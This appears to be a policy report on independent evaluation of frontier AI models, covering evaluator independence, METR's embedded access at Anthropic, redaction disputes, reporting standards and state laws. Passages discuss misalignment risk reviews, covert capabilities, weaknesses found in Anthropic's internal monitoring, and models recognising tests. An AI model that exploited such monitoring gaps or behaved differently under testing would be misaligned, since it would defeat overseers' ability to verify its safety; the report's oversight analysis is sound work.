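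Like the studies of FDA summaries, this one measures what companies disclose, so companies may have acted on some of the warnings counted in the 86%. A developer would count as giving no response if it quietly fixed a fault or announced a new safeguard without crediting the evaluator. But outsiders cannot distinguish a quiet repair from neglect, so a reviewer should give no credit for undocumented repairs.

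Developers could easily supply the missing record, as OpenAI did for the recommendations on gpt-oss. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes that the company give the evaluator and an oversight body a written account of what it did and why. The evaluator would then retest the model and check whether the repair had caused new faults.

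### A minimum specification

For every release, a reviewer should be able to tick off the following:

- The evaluator had the release claim and its limit in writing before testing began.
- The evaluator tested the model with safeguards on and off.
- The evaluator reran the decisive tests on the exact version due for release.
- The developer answered every serious finding in writing.
- The evaluator retested each repair on tasks the developer had not seen.

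Other requirements should depend on the seriousness of the risk.

| Requirement | Minor update, far from any threshold | Large gain in ability, or close to a threshold | Threshold crossed, or weights open to download |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method review | Every test that has changed | Every test behind the release claim | The same, by two separate organisations |
| Replication | A random sample of results | Every result near its limit | Every result on which the release depends |
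| Independent testing | Automated tests with hidden tasks | The same, plus expert red teaming | The same, plus a study of human users where this is safe |
| Access | AL1, except for time | AL2 | AL3, or a written reason for each item withheld |
| Working time | 10 business days | 20 business days | More than 20 business days |

Ten days for a minor update is half of what Charnock and colleagues recommend, but it matches the UK institute's estimate for light testing with a report. If those tests produce a surprising result, the release should move to the next column and the evaluator should get more time. If an evaluator lacks the computers for an experiment, the developer can run it following the evaluator's instructions. If the evaluator runs out of time, as Apollo expected to with Opus 4.6, the reviewer should leave the box unticked.

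## Decide who may check, and on what terms

Outside testing is worth much less if the developer chose a friendly evaluator, wrote its questions and could have stopped it from publishing. Developers call many different arrangements "independent", so a reviewer should ask for documents on each aspect of independence.

### Six parts of independence

| Part | What to ask | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
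| Ownership | Does the developer own or govern any of the evaluator? Do the evaluator's staff hold the developer's shares? | Ownership records and signed staff declarations |
| Payment | Who pays, in cash or in kind, and does any of it depend on the findings? | The contract and the evaluator's accounts |
| Choice of questions | Who wrote the scope, and can the evaluator add to it? | The contract and a list of refused requests |
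| Control over publication | Can the developer block, edit or delay the report? | The publication clause and a list of redactions |
| Protection from retaliation | Can the developer sue or end access after bad news? | The termination clause and the evaluator's other funding |
| Staff ties | Do the testers have friends, relatives, former colleagues or job offers at the developer? | Declarations of interest and rules on changing jobs |

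The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) took no payment for its audit of Google DeepMind, according to *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). AVERI refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives, but it accepts credits for using the models of six companies, including DeepMind. Heavy testing is expensive, and credits that an evaluator can spend only on testing are less tempting than cash. Still, an evaluator that needs credits for all its research would suffer if the developer withdrew them, so it should publish their market value as a share of its budget.

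The choice of questions can matter as much as money. In the weapons example, the developer could hire a laboratory with no ties to it and ask only whether the app refuses requests in English. The laboratory could answer honestly and never discover that the safeguards fail in Russian. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that auditors set their own measures and criteria instead of just confirming the company's. Brundage heads AVERI, and his co-authors include staff of several other evaluators, who would gain work if companies followed the advice.

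They also want standard contract terms, to stop companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor. Suppose five honest evaluators each have a 10% chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous model. A developer that hires them one after another until one clears the model, then publishes only that report, has a 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%, chance of success. A public register of every engagement, filled in before the work begins, would expose this.

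Ties between evaluators' staff and developers are hard to avoid because few people outside the developers know how to test frontier models. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) explains the decision to join METR within weeks of leaving Anthropic. Someone with that background knows where to look for problems, but may also have to judge friends' work. Brundage and colleagues propose cooling-off periods for moves in both directions. Such a rule would let METR hire people from Anthropic but keep them off its assessments of Anthropic for, say, a year.

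### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues also propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit can justify, whereas the access levels in the previous section describe only what the evaluator can use.

| Level | What it requires | What the auditor can conclude | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Some non-public access, with heavy reliance on what the company provides | Mainly whether one system has the properties claimed for it | Baseline for all frontier AI now |
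| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a broader look at the company | How well the company manages its risks, with fewer assumptions | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Examination of all the relevant systems, processes and risks, with little taken on trust | A firmer judgement of the whole company, but without ruling out serious deception | Not yet feasible, so run pilots |
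| AAL-4 | Enough verification to detect deception by the company | That the company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters | Not yet feasible, so run pilots after AAL-3 |

AAL-1 matches the best current practice. At that level, an auditor of the weapons claim could report that the version it received gave no usable help in 3,000 attempts, but it would have to trust the company to release the same version to the public. At AAL-2, the auditor might also inspect deployment records, interview the engineers, and ask whether staff are already using a more dangerous model internally. At AAL-4, the auditor could rule out the possibility that the company had deliberately swapped one version for another.

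A higher level means a more trustworthy audit, not a safer model, and a model can fail an audit at any level. Developers will be tempted to advertise "AAL-2" as a safety rating, so the label should always appear with the auditor's conclusion.

### The September 2026 letter and Anthropic's terms

In September 2026, the heads of several frontier AI companies called for embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations responded with an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which lists five conditions for making such work credible. The signatories include the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, and people at METR, AVERI, SecureBio and Transluce.

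On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. The Ukrainian news article *Anthropic lets independent researchers look "under the hood" with employee-level access* (Sizov, 2026) describes the terms in more detail.

| Condition | What the signatories ask for | What Anthropic gave METR |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | No ownership or governance by AI companies, no other significant business with them, no payment that depends on findings, and full editorial control | METR takes no payment but accepts free use of the models |
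| Several viewpoints | Multiple expert organisations, free to explain where they disagree | METR's team works alongside other evaluators, including SecureBio and Accenture |
| Transparency | Published methods, findings and terms, direct contact with the board, and time-limited redactions for listed reasons only | METR publishes its own results, and Anthropic cannot veto them but can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance |
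| No retaliation | Protection from lawsuits, and funding that survives bad news | Donors fund METR, but Anthropic controls its access |
| Access | The same systems, data, tools and offices as senior staff who assess similar risks, and candid private talks with employees | Six people have company laptops, office space and roughly the tools of Anthropic's own risk teams, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as colleagues |

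The terms match the letter most closely on access. Their publication rules are a clear improvement on METR's earlier agreements. Before 2026, some companies required METR to submit certain evaluation reports for approval. Anthropic may redact several categories of information, including customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed.

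Even narrow categories of permitted redactions can cover a lot of evidence. In its November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, METR reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The letter might not have prevented this, because it permits redactions to protect critical intellectual property. A better clause would also require the company to offer a less detailed substitute for each redaction, such as a range in place of an exact figure.

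Accenture is a less obvious choice than METR because it helps its clients adopt Claude, so it would have trouble meeting the letter's condition on other significant business. It may still be a competent evaluator, but Anthropic should not count its opinion as independent in the letter's sense.

### METR's review of 20 October 2026

Five days after the announcement, METR published its review of the misalignment section in Anthropic's August risk report. The review did not benefit from the new terms, since Jurkovic and colleagues had agreed to do it earlier. They worked from the internal report alone and call the result relatively lightweight. Anthropic did not use its power to veto or redact the review, and its feedback led to limited changes that did not alter any conclusions.

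Anthropic had given three main reasons for thinking the risk was low. Its models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harm unnoticed. They were also unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment. And if a model did misbehave, safeguards such as monitoring would probably prevent a catastrophe.

Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put much less weight on the safeguards and the alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After reading examples that Anthropic had included only in the internal version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than an outsider would conclude from the public report.

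METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk is low, but the reasons matter more for the next release. If a later model is much more capable, the main reason would no longer hold, and Anthropic would have to rely on the evidence about alignment and safeguards, which METR found weak.

METR was also not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk, so its agreement is weaker evidence that the risk is low. Suppose a reader starts out 80% sure that the risk is low. If METR would call the risk low in 95% of cases where it is low and 70% of cases where it is high, a low-risk verdict raises the reader's confidence only to 84%. If METR would make that mistake in just 20% of high-risk cases, the reader's confidence would rise to 95%. These percentages are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones for any evaluator, although planted problems could test human reviewers as well as AI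 ones.

The veto did no visible harm here, since Anthropic allowed a critical review to be published. But readers who see only published reviews cannot know whether a company has blocked others. METR handled company feedback better in May, when it reviewed an earlier Anthropic report. It published both its original review and an updated one, with an appendix on the differences, so readers could see what had changed after Anthropic agreed to revise its report.

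### Is METR a meaningful check?

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that it is not. Gyges wrote in September, after Anthropic had promised to embed evaluators but before it announced the terms.

The most serious objection is about social ties. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the independence rules for accountants would probably require METR to withdraw. METR replies that accurate and impartial assessment is its highest priority, and its conflict-of-interest policy commits it to disclose any conflict it cannot remove. Disclosure is useful, but readers still cannot tell how much a friendship affected a judgement. Gyges's suggestion that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts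 publicly is sensible and would cost little.

METR's funding is harder to assess. METR takes no cash from AI companies for its evaluations and no donations from employees of frontier AI companies, but it accepts free use of the companies' models, which Gyges believes is worth millions of dollars. Gyges also traces a $10 million grant that METR received through a programme at the research organisation RAND back to Coefficient Giving, a funder whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. Gyges suspects that Coefficient Giving always intended the money for METR, but admits to having no proof. METR's *Updates* page records about $71 million in commitments over six months, so a single $10 million grant would not decide whether METR survives, but a group of donors with similar investments could still influence it.

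Gyges points out that METR has about 35 employees, few of whom test models, while Anthropic has thousands of staff and millions of users. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that for its November assessment, METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people at Anthropic for eleven weeks, and that they held about fifteen interviews. A small team can still find serious faults. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. But finding some faults is much easier than showing that no serious ones remain, and a team of six cannot show that for a company of Anthropic's size.

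Gyges's last objection is that Anthropic can remove METR at any time. Anthropic has compared its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station in large banks. Gyges replies that bank examiners work for the government, have legal powers, and don't need the bank's permission to stay. Gyges is right, and no publication clause would change this. METR does not claim such authority. An earlier post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, stated that METR had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight. In 2026 METR also said that its pilot assessment of several companies was not designed for robust accountability.

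METR's best defence is that it has published conclusions unfavourable to Anthropic, including its criticism of the February risk report. This shows that METR is willing to criticise, but no published record could show that friendship or the hope of future access never softened its wording. It is fairest to treat METR's reports as useful expert evidence that cannot replace the work of a regulator.

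### Why access is not evidence

An evaluator with no conflicts of interest and access to a company's systems may still have little to report. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to make the results of outside access useful. An evaluator turns access into evidence by asking a definite question, choosing a method that could give an unwelcome answer, and keeping a record that someone else can check.

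If embedded evaluators spend a month at the hypothetical developer, read thousands of messages and are reassured, a reader learns that they saw nothing alarming, but not whether they would have noticed a problem. If they instead draw 500 internal coding sessions at random from a complete list and find none in which an agent exceeded its permissions, the reader can calculate an upper bound of about 0.6% on the share of sessions with a violation the evaluators could recognise.

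Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models, similarly told TechCrunch that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Good tests do not exist yet for some dangers. Cotra writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control.

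Access still helps in those cases, because evaluators can see which evidence the company ignored and develop better tests. They should describe the result as an informed judgement and state what finding would have changed their minds.

### How medicine limits the same conflict

Medical device makers in the United States also pay for their own review, through user fees to the FDA. The law sets the fee, and the maker owes it whether or not the FDA authorises the device. The maker cannot offer more for a favourable decision or take its application to a competing agency. Reviewers are government employees and generally may not hold shares in the companies they regulate. The FDA itself still depends on the industry's money and negotiates review deadlines with the industry every few years, which may push it to review faster.

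The conflict is stronger in Europe, where manufacturers choose their notified body, but EU law limits shopping around. A manufacturer may not apply to two notified bodies at once for the same assessment, and it must disclose earlier applications that it withdrew or that another body refused. National authorities monitor the notified bodies and can withdraw their status.

These bodies have failed badly at least once. For years, the French company Poly Implant Prothèse filled breast implants with unapproved industrial silicone while TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, certified its quality system. The company knew when the auditors were coming and could hide the material. The EU now requires unannounced visits. Embedded AI evaluators have an advantage because they can inspect internal systems on any working day, provided the developer hasn't limited what their accounts can access.

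Frontier AI evaluators mostly avoid direct payment from developers, so in that respect they have a weaker conflict of interest than notified bodies. But notified bodies have legal status. A manufacturer that dismisses one cannot sell its device until another approves it, whereas a frontier developer that dismisses METR can usually still release its model, though some new laws create audit duties.

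### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it improves | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Several evaluators at once | One group's blind spots or friendships matter less | They may share funders, methods and social circles |
| Pooled industry funding | No developer pays for its own verdict | The industry can keep the whole pool small |
| Public funding | The evaluator doesn't need the industry's money | Budgets depend on politics |
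| Licensed verification organisations | Someone can strike off a lax evaluator | Developers may choose the most lenient licence holder |
| Government testers | They can hold secret weapons tasks, and may have legal powers | They need scarce experts and may face political pressure |

If two evaluators each have a 10% chance of missing a fault and work independently, both will miss it only 1% of the time. If they use the same tests and belong to the same social circle, the figure could be close to 10%. A developer should therefore choose evaluators with different funding and methods.

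Brundage has suggested pooled industry funding to pay for audits at scale. This works best if someone other than the developers assigns the evaluators. Otherwise, an evaluator still has a reason to please the company that might choose it next. Public funding has the same weakness if the developer chooses the evaluator.

Under proposals for independent verification organisations, a government would license private bodies to check developers against goals that it sets. This resembles the European system of notified bodies, and it would need similar rules to stop developers from shopping around for a lenient checker. Brundage and colleagues want a further body to audit the auditors, with power to revoke their accreditation, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit US public companies. However, licensing depends on a good test of competence,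 and the settled standards that such a test needs do not yet exist for several of the worst risks.

Government testers are the best choice for weapons risks, partly because they have no commercial need for a developer's goodwill. But they should not be the only testers, because a government may want a model released quickly for military or economic reasons. Brundage and colleagues also doubt that governments alone would have enough expertise and agility.

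The strongest arrangement would combine a pooled or public fund, an outside body that assigns evaluators, and government testing for weapons. A developer preparing a release today has none of this to rely on, but it can put better terms into its contracts:

- At least two evaluators, with different main funders, examine each serious risk.
- Each evaluator can add questions, and the developer answers any refusal in writing.
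- The developer has ten working days to request redactions from a fixed list and cannot veto the report.
- Nobody assesses a developer that employed them in the past year.
- If the developer ends access early, it must give written reasons, which the evaluator may publish.

The last term would make the removal of an evaluator public before the model reached its users, though it would not stop a determined company from removing one.

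## Publish enough for others to check the reasoning

Most people who rely on a release decision see only a system card and perhaps a short outside review. They cannot rerun the tests because they lack an evaluator's access, but they can judge whether the conclusion follows from the results if the developer publishes the right details.

### The STREAM reporting standard

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) list 28 criteria for reporting automated tests of chemical and biological capabilities. They consulted 23 experts from governments, AI companies, universities and civil society. Few tests have to meet all 28 criteria, because some are alternatives, such as those for human and AI graders.

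| Category | What the developer should report | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | The danger the test relates to, the results that would rule a dangerous ability in or out, and an example question with an answer | "Biology questions" could mean recalling facts or planning an experiment |
| Construction and scoring | The number and type of questions, how the marking criteria were written and checked, who or what graded the answers, and how well graders agreed | With only 33 questions, a score of 20 has a 95% confidence interval from 44% to 75% |
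| Elicitation | The exact model version, the safeguards that were on, and the methods used to draw out its ability | A refusal or a small budget can look like inability |
| Model performance | Average or best scores, their uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions | The best of ten runs may be far above the average |
| Baseline | Human scores, who the people were and how they were tested, or another comparison and the reason for using it | A score of 40% is more worrying if experts score 30% |
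| Interpretation | The overall conclusion, what would have falsified it, a forecast for later models, the time allowed to study the results before release, and any notable disagreements | A team with one day to interpret a surprising result may have had little choice but to explain it away |

Each criterion has a minimum list and a full-credit list. A developer partly satisfies the criterion by reporting everything on the minimum list, and fully satisfies it by also reporting all or most of the full-credit list. If a detail is too dangerous to publish, the developer can give it to an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, and include that party's statement in the report.

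STREAM covers how well a developer describes a test, not how good the test is. A clear account of a bad test could get full marks, just as a medical device can have a transparent summary and weak evidence. But readers need the description to find out that the test is bad. The first version leaves out uplift studies and red teaming. McCaslin and colleagues think STREAM would be fairly easy to extend to other dangers, such as cyberattacks.

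### How three model reports scored

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied STREAM, a standard all three had helped to write, to three reports from spring 2025 that were among the most detailed of their time. Two analysts rated most of the tests separately, all three researchers settled disagreements, and the companies could comment before the ratings were final.

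| Model report | Test | Criteria at least partly met |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | Open-ended questions on laboratory protocols | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| OpenAI's o3 | Long-form questions on biological risk | 8 of 22 (36%) |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 | Its best-reported test | 11 of 23 (48%) |
| Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro | Its best-reported tests | 5 of 19 (26%) |

The companies published these reports before STREAM existed, so the scores reflect ordinary practice, not a failure to follow the standard. Of the 23 criteria that apply to individual tests, 16 were partly or fully met by at least one company, so a developer could improve its reporting a good deal by copying its competitors. For example, Google gave confidence intervals for a virology test but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores for their versions of the test but no confidence intervals.

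No report included an example question, gave full details of elicitation, or specified a result that would have disproved its conclusion. The last omission is the most serious for a release decision, because readers can't tell whether the developer would have accepted an unfavorable result.

Small omissions can change what a reader concludes. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, and the results showed steady improvement. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores, the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the others. The comparison slightly favored the model because the experts had taken a harder version of the virology test.

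In OpenAI's report, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on the virology test, which suggested no progress. OpenAI had used a format with one correct choice per question. SecureBio, which created the test, later ran both models in a harder format that required every correct choice, and o3 scored 44% against 35% for o1. SecureBio published its recommendation of the harder format after the o3 report, so OpenAI could not have known about it. But a warning that the easier format might be saturated would have stopped readers from treating the tie as reassurance.

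A broader measure from later in 2025, the Foundation Model Transparency Index, suggests that reporting had not improved much. It gave AI developers an average of 40 out of 100, according to *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026). No major developer adequately disclosed how far its test questions overlapped with its training data. The index did not repeat the STREAM ratings, so it cannot show whether the three companies had fixed the gaps Reed and colleagues found.

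### What the public, regulators and evaluators should see

A developer that decides not to publish a detail can still show it to a regulator, or to an outside evaluator whose staff have passed security checks and accepted confidentiality terms.

| Information | Public | Regulator | Cleared evaluator | Reason for any limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim, pass rule, number of tasks, results, grader's error rates | All | All | All | None |
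| Test tasks | One example, with dangerous details removed | Full set on request | Full set | Misuse, or spoiling the test |
| Successful jailbreaks and the answers they produced | Number and general type | Full details, for specialist staff | Full details in its field | Misuse |
| Transcripts of test runs | Short extracts | Any it asks for | All, or a random sample of its choosing | Misuse, trade secrets |
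| Training methods and computing power | Ranges, where the claim depends on them | Exact figures | Exact figures the claim depends on | Trade secrets |

The risk of misuse is a good reason to withhold a detail if it would give an attacker help that public sources don't. A specialist outside the company should decide whether it would, because the company also has commercial reasons to withhold it.

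A trade secret deserves protection from people who could profit from it. A developer that withholds an exact figure for this reason should be able to explain how a competitor would use the figure and why it can't publish a range instead. Trade secrecy rarely justifies withholding information from a regulator that is legally required to keep it confidential.

Publishing tasks can spoil a test because later models may train on them, though publishing one example from a test with 3,000 prompts spoils very little of it. This reason for withholding tasks no longer applies once the developer stops using them, so each restriction should have a review date.

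Whichever of the three reasons a developer gives for withholding a measurement, readers can compare its system cards to see whether it published the same measurement when the result was better. If it publishes its grader's error rate when the rate is 2% but calls it confidential when it is 20%, it is protecting its reputation.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic, with most of the key evidence redacted

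Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic gave METR internal benchmark scores, training metrics, forecasts and interviews. According to Brinsa, METR did not ask to try the unreleased models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. Bot Mutiny summarises the public evidence, which rests on an index of benchmark scores. Since October 2025, the index had risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

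Readers can argue about that index, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. The withheld items included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

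The table shows which parts of the argument readers have to take on trust. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists among the central conclusions that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, then notes that Anthropic had redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Mowshowitz also infers that METR had a stronger case than it was allowed to publish. That inference may be too confident, because METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another team might have read the evidence differently, and the public can't check.

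Redaction varies across METR's other reports. For its February to March 2026 study of four companies, METR said that nothing important to its conclusions had been redacted, except where noted. Sato, of METR, listed three kinds of material removed from METR's evaluation of GPT-5, including longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and said that none had affected the conclusions. For a 2025 report on sabotage risk, Anthropic gave METR both the redacted and unredacted drafts so that METR could assess the redactions.

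A review can also depend on private evidence even when none of its own text is redacted. The evidence for METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* included a confidential supplement with some of Anthropic's internal monitoring results. Evaluators should therefore report both what the company removed and how much of their conclusion depends on unpublished evidence.

The November redactions led to a dispute between Anthropic and the UK House of Commons committee that covers business and science. On 27 November, the committee wrote to the company about the report. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company could not provide the full version or the omitted information. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off the company was still assessing. The same day Byrne (2026), who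 chairs the committee, asked for a confidential copy by 11 December, arguing that a reason not to publish material did not rule out showing it to a committee in private.

Byrne is right about the reason Anthropic gave. The committee doesn't build AI models, so the information could help a competitor only if somebody leaked it. A leak is a real risk, and few members of Parliament could interpret estimates of algorithmic progress anyway. Anthropic could instead show the evidence to the UK AI Security Institute, which it already works with, and let the institute tell the committee whether it agrees with METR.

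### Publishing evidence or checking it in confidence

Six weeks before METR's assessment appeared, Cotra argued for "evidence transparency". She works at METR but was giving her own views. She argued that evaluators should publish as much as possible of the evidence behind their conclusions, so that readers who trust their honesty can check the conclusions without having to trust their judgement. She was writing about the risk that people lose control of AI. Because companies make few precise claims about that risk, she thinks evaluators should spend less effort verifying claims and more producing evidence, by forming hypotheses and finding ways to test them.

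Cotra sees three benefits in publishing. Companies can learn one another's safety methods in enough detail to try them, which is hard to arrange privately between competitors. Outside scientists, who would suffer from a catastrophe but gain much less from faster development, can help set standards. And other experts can judge the evaluators. If an evaluator publishes only a verdict, readers can't tell a careful investigation from a lenient one, and companies can hire whoever is easiest on them.

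One reason to check evidence confidentially is that some of it, such as working instructions for a weapon, should never be published. Confidentiality may also persuade companies to show evaluators more. Anthropic says its evaluators get deep access to material it won't publish and, in exchange, share evidence and reasoned conclusions. Anthropic might not have given METR its training metrics if everything METR saw had to be published. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them if they were needed to get the report.

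Safety is also an argument for some commercial secrecy. Methods that double the speed of AI research would be valuable to competitors, and publishing them could accelerate the development that worries evaluators. But this argument always favours the company's commercial interests, so someone outside the company should decide when it applies.

Confidential checking works best for claims that a single calculation can settle. When the evidence has several plausible readings, as in METR's assessment, confidential checking works badly because the verdict depends on judgements that nobody else can examine. Cotra's argument is strongest in those cases. She concedes that perfect transparency is impossible, and METR did not publish its prompts or code for an earlier investigation into an incident at Hugging Face.

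When a company won't publish ambiguous evidence, a second team cleared to read it should write down its conclusion before seeing the first team's. If METR had estimated a factor of 2 and the second team 1.3, the public would have learned that the two teams interpreted the evidence differently, even without seeing it.

A developer planning to release a model next month needs someone to check the claims on which the release depends, even though Cotra's preference for producing evidence over verifying claims suits a young science. The developer can also add to the field's evidence by publishing the data from that check.

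### Weaker disclosure, weaker claims

In a May 2026 paper addressed to NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, Vishwarupe and colleagues propose a rule for what a developer may conclude from evidence it keeps private. They argue that the claims with the greatest consequences are often the least reproducible. Researchers usually publish the code and data behind an ordinary image-recognition result, but a claim that a model is safe enough to release may rest on a paragraph of prose. They rated reproducibility by judgement rather than measurement, but their ratings fit what Reed and colleagues found.

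One proposal would require authors to list every safety claim in a paper and state each claim's scope, the materials needed to check it and the sources of uncertainty. Each claim would then go into one of three tiers.

| Tier | What the authors share | What they may claim |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Prompts, code, marking instructions, the model version and enough guidance to rerun the test | Anything the results support |
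| Controlled | The same kind of material, privately, with a confidential panel or approved auditors, plus a public summary and reasons for each redaction | A strong but qualified conclusion |
| Restricted | Only the claim and the reasons why even confidential review is impossible | Background information, but not that a model is below a danger threshold or fit for release |

Reviewers could challenge the choice of tier, so authors could not label a result as restricted just to avoid scrutiny. The rule would cover claims that a model should be released or that its safeguards are adequate, but not a benchmark score reported without such a claim.

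Developers publish system cards on their own websites, so they can ignore a conference's rules. The restricted tier could also be hard on a developer whose weapons tests are too dangerous to share. But a developer willing to release a model to millions of people on the strength of a test should be able to show that test to a few cleared specialists in a government laboratory. If it can't, outsiders should not count the test as a reason to release the model, though it may still give the developer a reason to stop the release.

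Anyone judging a release can apply the same rule without waiting for NeurIPS. They would accept a claim of "below the limit" only if the evidence was public or independent reviewers had examined it in confidence.

### A specimen disclosure for one test

The following page reports the hypothetical developer's weapons test, with invented entries. The developer ran 3,600 prompts instead of 3,000 because its grader misses about a tenth of harmful answers. A reader can check the main result by dividing 3 by 3,240 (3,600 × 0.90), which gives an upper bound of about 0.09%. Nothing on the page would help anyone make a weapon, and a developer that had followed its own protocol would already have all the information.

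| Item | Disclosure |
|---|---|
| Claim | Untrained users of the public app get usable dangerous help with a biological weapon in fewer than 1 in 1,000 attempts |
| Not covered | Trained biologists, business customers, and languages other than the six tested |
| Version tested | Build 7.3, with all public safeguards on, identical to the released build |
| Pass rule | No confirmed failures. Lodged with an outside evaluator on 2 March, two weeks before the test |
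| Test | 3,600 new prompts by 14 specialist writers, one conversation of up to 20 messages for each |
| Example | A user who claims to be writing a thriller asks for a realistic method [details removed]. The app declined and offered help with the plot |
| Grading | An AI grader flagged 71 answers. Three specialists read all 71, plus 300 random answers from the rest |
| Grader's accuracy | Caught 360 of 400 harmful answers (90%, interval 87% to 93%) and cleared 980 of 1,000 harmless ones (98%, interval 97% to 99%) |
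| Result | No confirmed failures. 95% upper bound 0.092%, or 0.096% if the grader caught only 87% of harmful answers |
| Signs that the model recognised a test | 144 conversations (4%). Without them, the upper bound is 0.096% |
| Other conditions | With the separate filter off, the same prompts produced 22 failures, so the claim depends on the filter |
| Comparison | The previous model, with its own safeguards on, had 4 failures on the same prompts |
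| Disagreements | One specialist considered two of the flagged answers usable. The other two did not, and the protocol gave the decision to the majority |
| Time to interpret | Ten working days between the final results and the release decision |
| Forecast | The next model will probably fail this test unless the filter improves |
| Withheld from the public | The other 3,599 prompts and the full text of flagged answers, because of misuse and planned reuse. Review date: 1 March next year |
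| Who has seen the withheld material | A government institute and one cleared evaluator. Both read the two disputed answers and agreed with the majority |
| Share of the conclusion that rests on private evidence | The specialists' verdicts on the 71 flagged answers. Readers can recalculate everything else from this page |

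## What the law already requires

A developer can release a frontier model in California, New York, Illinois or the EU without any outside body's approval. By contrast, a company needs FDA authorization to sell a medical device such as IDx-DR. The law does require the largest AI developers to publish how they manage the worst risks and to report some serious incidents, and a few rules involve outside checkers.

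| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code | US Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, but frameworks and audits start in 2028 | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | June 2026 |
| Which developers | Mainly those with over $500 million in revenue | As in California | As in California | Those whose models pose "systemic risk" | Those that volunteer |
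| What they must test | Catastrophic risks, by methods they choose | As in California | As in California | Systemic risks, by state-of-the-art methods | Nothing, but the government tests cyber capability |
| Who checks | The attorney general, if something looks wrong | A new state office and the attorney general | A yearly independent auditor and the attorney general | Outside evaluators, with exceptions, and the European Commission | The National Security Agency, with other agencies |
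| When | After release | After release | After release | Evaluators before release, the Commission usually after | Before release |
| What is public | Framework and summary of results | As in California | The same, plus a redacted audit report | Summaries, where needed to manage the risk | Nothing required |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | As in New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None |
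| Approval needed for release | No | No | No | No | No |

### What the three states require

California's SB 53 (2025), New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) share most of their wording. They cover models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. They address catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm must result from the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

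California and New York require a large developer to publish a framework explaining how it sets thresholds, assesses models against them, uses outside evaluators and decides on release. By the day it releases a new model, the developer must also publish a transparency report summarising its risk assessments, their results and how far outside evaluators were involved. A system card can serve as the report. The two states' requirements for frameworks and reports are identical, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

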